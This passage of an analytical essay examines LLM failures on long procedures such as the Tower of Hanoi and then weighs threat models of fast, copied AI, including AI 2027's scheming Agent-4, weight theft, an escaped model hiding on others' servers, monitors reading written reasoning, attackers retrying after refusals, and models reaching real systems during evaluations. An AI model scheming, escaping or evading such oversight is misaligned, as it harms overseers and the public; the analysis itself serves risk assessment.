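
where c is the length of the task. Take the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At half that length, this formula gives 94% accuracy, and at double the length it gives 16%. A constant error rate would give 71% and 25%. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which can look like a sudden breakdown even if only the length has changed.

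The fit was very good on most of the tasks, but it failed completely on one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also finds that real results are sometimes better and sometimes worse than simple compounding predicts.

A single wrong value can also persist long after the step that caused it. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row and number each one. It never miscounted in 20 runs (8,000 steps). But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs.

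Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own lines to be ten too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in every run. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps. A program can supply this reminder with very little computation, but it has to do the counting itself.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long procedures uses the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. The same short rule gives every move, but solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

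In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

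Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning. Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, listing the Tower of Hanoi solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks but some 82,000 for 13, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Apple had also included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, in which groups of actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

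The objection about River Crossing was right, and Apple dropped the impossible cases from its revised paper. The output limit explains much less. The models Apple tested usually made their first wrong move long before they reached the limit, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. By Lawsen's own calculation, models would reach the limit at 12 or 13 disks, well above the point where most of them failed.

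Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still ran into trouble at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks onward, often moving back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, the model solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution is evidently a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

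Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out. Small Qwen3 models failed once they could no longer run their own code, which suggests that knowing a method and executing it are separate abilities. Apple excluded tools on purpose, comparing them to software in an exam that asks students to integrate by hand. That is a reasonable way to test native execution, but a failure of execution is weak evidence that a model can't reason. Raju and Netrapalli offer accumulated noise as an alternative explanation for such results, but noise doesn't obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with ten.

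The problem persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similarly sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi in a study that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

### A million steps without an error

Five months after Apple's paper, a team led by Cognizant AI Lab solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

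The program calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to a fresh call, so no long history builds up. The program discards replies that run past 750 tokens or have the wrong format, since these often come from confused reasoning. For each move, it repeats the call until one answer has appeared three more times than any other.

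If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer is 99% likely to be correct and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which gives a 34% chance of finishing all 20 disks without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises this to 99%. If each answer is 99.9% likely to be correct, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance, while a single unchecked answer per step would give almost none. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't require many more votes per step.

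The system made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that stronger reasoning models would have cost more, even with fewer errors. This is a very clear case of progress through scaffolding, since the model was small and nobody retrained it.

However, the design depends on people to supply both the strategy and the division into steps, and few real tasks come with either. It also requires the right answer at each step to be more likely than any wrong one, and the errors to be mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong in both, but in the full run one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

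Splitting the task seems essential to making the votes useful, since Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on whole answers made runs only slightly longer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure at eight disks suggests that splitting isn't enough by itself. Having a strategy isn't enough either, since it made almost no difference in Apple's test.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which the recipe fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With 15 pieces on each side, that is 255 moves, the same as for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. They gave several models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, with voting. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side and 96% of the time with 16, but never with 15.

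Extra votes couldn't help GPT-5.2 with 15 pieces because its errors were concentrated in a few positions, where it chose the wrong move more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different positions, so a mixture of models might succeed.

Pushkin and Abbé instead asked for the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, starting from both the current position and the one before. A bad move can then cause a visible problem a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 0% to 100% with 15 pieces and from 0% to 80% with 17. Splitting a task into the smallest steps can therefore remove information that the model needs.

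Neither method makes the procedure fast. The votes for one move can happen at the same time, but the moves have to be made in order. If each move took a second, the 20-disk puzzle would take 12 days, while an ordinary program lists the same moves in well under a second.

### One model in two setups

Scaffolding can matter a lot, and the newest example is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which OpenAI's software greatly helped GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, that model's successor, scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

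The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detailed figures for the earlier model, which ran at every level of reasoning in both setups:

| Reasoning level | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
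| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

It is hard to divide credit for these gains between reasoning and the setup because each one's share depends on which is added first. Going from no reasoning in the standard setup to maximum reasoning in the adapted one adds 63.4 points. If reasoning is added first, it accounts for 27.5 of those points and the setup for 35.9. If the setup is changed first, it accounts for 61.5 and reasoning for 1.9. Both calculations are correct, so a statement such as "reasoning produced 40% of the gain" has no fixed meaning here.

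In the row for no reasoning, the score still rose by 61.5 points with the adapted setup. There was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping more of the conversation.

Scaffolding accounts for only part of the result. Leading models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026). About six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in a setup that gave it little help. Most of that rise probably came from training, including training in how to reason, because a model has to work out how a game works before software can preserve what it has learned. GPT-6.2 Astra then gained another 7.6 points on the same standard setup.

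Coding tools have a similar but weaker effect on tasks that require a model to build simulated 3D worlds in code. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) reports that on one such task, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps when the model ran on its own, but declined more gradually when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. GPT-6 Astra held up best in OpenAI's equivalent program. Even in Claude Code, Fable's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences.

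### Which cause explains which improvement?

The evidence suggests that models have become better at calculation through longer written reasoning. This seems to explain most of the improvement on long multiplication, and the jump from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 on running totals is the same kind of improvement. Training still matters, because a model has to learn to use the extra tokens. Scaffolding is still the practical choice for tasks that need exact results.

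Recall depends more on size, since reasoning can recover only facts the weights already contain. Size also seems to help a model remember what it read earlier in a task. Serval's 8-billion-parameter model failed to recognise 20 of 80 records it had seen 150 steps before, and larger models in the same family made fewer such errors. But adding a search engine, a form of scaffolding, gives a model broad recall with far fewer resources than scaling does.

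Most of the gain in serial depth has come from written reasoning, because the depth of a single forward pass has grown slowly. GPT-6 Astra's progress on questions it must answer immediately suggests that better weights or a new design, perhaps a looped one, also contribute. Scaffolding can extend the chain of reasoning to a million steps, but so far only where someone has divided the task into pieces that the model usually gets right.

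Speed, by contrast, improves mainly through faster chips and better software for running models. Larger models and longer reasoning make a system slower. Scaffolding can save time by avoiding repeated work. ARC Prize found that Astra's runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall in the adapted setup. The largest savings come when a model can hand the whole procedure to a processor. GPT-4.1 mini needed more than three million calls to solve the 20-disk puzzle, while the programs that Lawsen's models wrote for 15 disks would solve it with one number changed.

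## What changes in threat models that assume superhuman recall, speed and copying?

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how something could go badly wrong. In many AI threat models, the machine thinks so fast, or runs in so many copies, that people lose control of it. The limits of current AI models weaken such an account only if one of its steps requires the AI model itself to have an advantage it lacks. If a calculator or database could supply that advantage instead, the limits weaken the account only slightly.

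### Four influential accounts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his simplest example, an emulated human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In a shorter text, Bostrom adds that better designs and learning algorithms may matter even more than processing power and memory.

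Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a short piece in the book's online supplement, compares the speeds of transistors and neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing neuron, at a billion switches a second it would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to illustrate what physics permits, not to forecast the speed of any particular machine.

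*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September, it runs 300,000 copies of the next model, Agent-4, which think roughly 50 times as fast as people. The company's staff can barely follow the research, and Agent-4 is willing to scheme against them.

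The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved back and forth. When it came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for such events, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly.

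The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They rely on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. This evidence is fairly loose, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The revisions mainly concern dates rather than how fast the copies would think.

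Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fortune (2026) reports that he asks readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He adds that the copies may be limited by how quickly the physical world or the software they work with responds.

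### Recall

None of the four accounts depends much on perfect recall. Bostrom's emulation would have an ordinary but very fast human memory. Amodei's geniuses need to know a great deal about many subjects, and the weights of a large model already supply that breadth. When an AI needs exact wording, such as a line from a software manual, it can look it up. The system as a whole then has exact recall even though the model doesn't, so the accounts' conclusions don't change.

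Learning on the job is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to trade experiences. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2's weights change every day as it trains on new data, and Agent-3 stores long-term memories as lists of numbers, some of them shared by all the agents in a company. Today's agents mostly leave each other written notes. If 200,000 agents relied on such notes, none could read them all, so many would repeat work others had already done.

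This would slow the fictional company down but probably wouldn't stop it. Human organisations also rely on written reports that nobody reads in full, and agents can search theirs in seconds. But the 300,000 copies would need better memory than current systems have to act as one well-informed group, which is how OpenBrain's staff come to talk about Agent-4.

### Serial speed

Speed has to come from the model itself, because tools can't do its thinking, except for the parts an ordinary program can take over. To compare the accounts with real models, we need a figure for how fast people think. *AI 2027* uses 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens a second. This is four times as fast as people talk, so it is fairly generous to humans.

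| Account | Speed compared with a person | Tokens a second this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10,000 to 1,000,000 times | 130,000 to 13 million |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10,000 times | 130,000 |
| *AI 2027* | 30 to 50 times | 400 to 670 |
| Amodei | 10 to 100 times | 130 to 1,300 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed of 750 tokens a second is already slightly above the speed Agent-4 needs and well within Amodei's range. At its standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, it is only four times as fast as a person by this measure. Bostrom's lower figure is over 170 times the model's top speed.

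The comparison is crude, because the amount of thought behind a token varies so much. It also ignores the hardware needed to run many fast copies at once. At 670 tokens a second each, 300,000 copies would produce about 200 million tokens a second. By Epoch AI's estimate for long prompts, they would have needed a large share of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, though the world's capacity has since grown several times over.

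So the two accounts with modest figures still hold, at least on speed. The other two describe machines that nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they never needed the full 10,000. They write that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be decisive, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who won with a fairly small lead. That is reasonable, but the argument then rests mostly on history and on what a small lead can achieve, and very little on transistors.

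### A workforce that thinks ten times as fast

Amodei's remark about slow surroundings matters more than it might seem. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI agents, each working on one research project at a time. Each project takes 100 hours. The agent spends 60 of those hours thinking, 15 waiting for tools such as compilers and search engines, and 25 waiting for experiments. The experiments run on separate chips, which can handle 300 at once. The company finishes 10 projects an hour and has about 250 experiments running at any time.

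If the agents think ten times as fast and nothing else changes, a project takes 6 + 15 + 25 = 46 hours, so the company could finish about 22 projects an hour. But that would require running 543 experiments at once, and the chips have room for only 300. This limits output to 12 projects an hour, a 20% increase, and each agent spends about 37 hours of every project waiting in a queue.

Ten times as many agents at the old speed would hit the same limit of 12 projects an hour. Extra speed is still more useful than extra agents when someone needs one answer quickly. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

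The agents could also use their speed to plan better experiments. If each agent thought for 18 hours instead of 6, and this halved the experiments it needed, a project would take 45.5 hours. The company would finish about 22 projects an hour, 2.2 times the original output, with only 275 experiments running. How much planning reduces the number of experiments is probably the most important number in the example and the hardest to estimate. It depends on what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running.

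So far, the example has assumed that faster thinking doesn't reduce the chips' total output. But high serial speed usually means fewer tokens per chip. Suppose the chips that run the agents were already fully busy, and running the agents faster halved the chips' total output. Without the extra planning, the company would then finish 5 projects an hour instead of 10, though each project would take 46 hours instead of 100.

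*AI 2027* allows for these bottlenecks. Its 50,000 programmers, running at 30 times normal speed, do the work of 1.5 million at normal speed, yet they make the company's algorithms improve only 4 times as fast. Copies of Agent-4, which are better researchers than any human, raise this to about 50 times, but a shortage of chips for experiments still holds them back. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that the story starts with AI research because agents inside a data centre avoid most of the delays of building factories or meeting regulations.

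The same tenfold increase in thinking speed would have a much larger effect on work that is mostly thinking. If an agent spent 90 hours of a 100-hour project thinking and 10 waiting, and needed no scarce equipment, the speedup would cut the project to 19 hours and raise the agent's output more than fivefold. Breaking into computers may be closer to this case than to research, since the target usually responds within a fraction of a second.

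### Copying

Copying is the assumption that holds up best, and all four accounts could use it. *AI 2027* describes how Chinese spies might steal Agent-2, a file of about 3 TB. They take about 100 GB from each of about 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious jump in network traffic. Each piece leaves the building in a couple of minutes, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. Nothing about neural networks makes this harder than stealing any other large file.

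Running the copy is harder than making it. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese company that gets Agent-2 advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. A model that escaped and copied itself would also be short of chips, and it would have to hide its use of other people's servers. Agent-2 might be able to do this for a while, but Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open how well it would manage after several weeks.

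Amodei's millions of copies are roughly in line with Li and Bye's estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run. His word "country" is more misleading than the number, because copies of one model mostly share the same knowledge and mistakes, unlike 50 million people. This hardly matters if the copies are doing 50 million unrelated tasks, but a plan that depended on a judgement they all got wrong would fail everywhere at once.

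Overseers can use copying too, to run tests that would be impossible on a human suspect. In *AI 2027*, the safety team gives a copy of Agent-3 a task, erases its memory, and gives it the same task again with a different explanation. If the answers differ, the team investigates.

### Do the limits make AI less dangerous?

The best argument that these limits reduce the threat is that each one gives people something to control. A large model can't run on a laptop, so it depends on chips that someone owns and can switch off. It needs tools for exact calculation and for anything it does outside the conversation, and the people who supply those tools can log or restrict their use. It mostly has to write out long chains of reasoning, and its memory from one day to the next is largely a file of notes, so a plot that took weeks would leave a lot of text behind.

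Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, misaligned goals would be much easier to notice, and their scenario would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

But someone has to read the text, and an agent running around the clock at 54 tokens a second writes nearly ten times faster than a person can read. Reading all of it would take about 40 full-time employees, so companies will have to leave most of the reading to other models, as OpenBrain does in the story. The written reasoning may also be misleading, as when Claude described carrying a 1 but had not done so.

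Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. They argue that people decide how much access an AI gets, however capable it is, and can limit that access with audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through important work, because organisations and laws change slowly. Their argument would hold even if models could calculate perfectly, because it depends on limits outside the machine.

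One argument against taking comfort from the limits is that tools are easy to provide. A company that buys an AI agent wants it to send emails and run code, which it can't do without tools. So people usually grant the access that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to restrict. Even careful companies can lose control of that access. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

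The limits also look severe mainly in comparison with a computer, and human defenders are slower still. A model that gets one in a hundred long additions wrong is a poor calculator but far better than any person doing the sums in their head. Attackers can also tolerate errors. A 2% success rate would be useless in accounting, but an agent that breaks into 2% of its targets gets into about 20 companies if it tries 1,000.

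Slow organisations delay the spread of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but this can be a weakness as well as a safeguard because it most delays people who need permission to use AI. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal can start using a new tool immediately, while a hospital has to test an automated defence before trusting it with patients' records.

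The limits seem to help most when a company monitors its own AI and is willing to restrict it. They do little against people who deliberately misuse AI, because those people control the tools and have no reason to read the logs.

Even the company's advantage could shrink. Overseers would lose much of the reasoning and notes they now read if models were designed to do more of their reasoning without writing it down and to store memories as numbers. The company could still control the chips and tools. *AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain adopts both changes in March 2027, and much of what later goes wrong in the scenario depends on them.

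### What attackers already gain

Recent reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks give some evidence about which advantages matter in practice. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 24 November 2026) describes a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers originally built to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NCSC officials say the change is in how quickly and persistently attackers can work, at low cost, when they combine this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

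The NCSC says none of the weaknesses are new and the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, compared with people working without them, the frameworks are faster, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so defenders can usually spot them, though future versions may be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

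These are mostly advantages of speed and copying, and attackers get them from the whole system, so the models don't need to be especially good. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many groups use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker starts a new session and tries again. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject its own commands into a database.

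An agent that never gets tired can test every way into a system, including those that people forgot because nobody checked them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point earlier in November. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he blames weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. The same technology also helps defenders. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

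The NCSC's findings show what attackers were doing in the autumn with cheap models, so they are a poor guide to what the best models could do. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than its earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same results.

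Sol is as easy to copy as Astra and can write far faster than any person, but neither advantage got it into the network. Speed and copying multiply whatever skill a model has, but they may add little on a task beyond that skill. Cheap open models already had enough skill for the familiar weaknesses in the NCSC's report. The network in Zero Energy required a better model, and once one existed, its owner could run thousands of copies. On the day of the institute's results, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).
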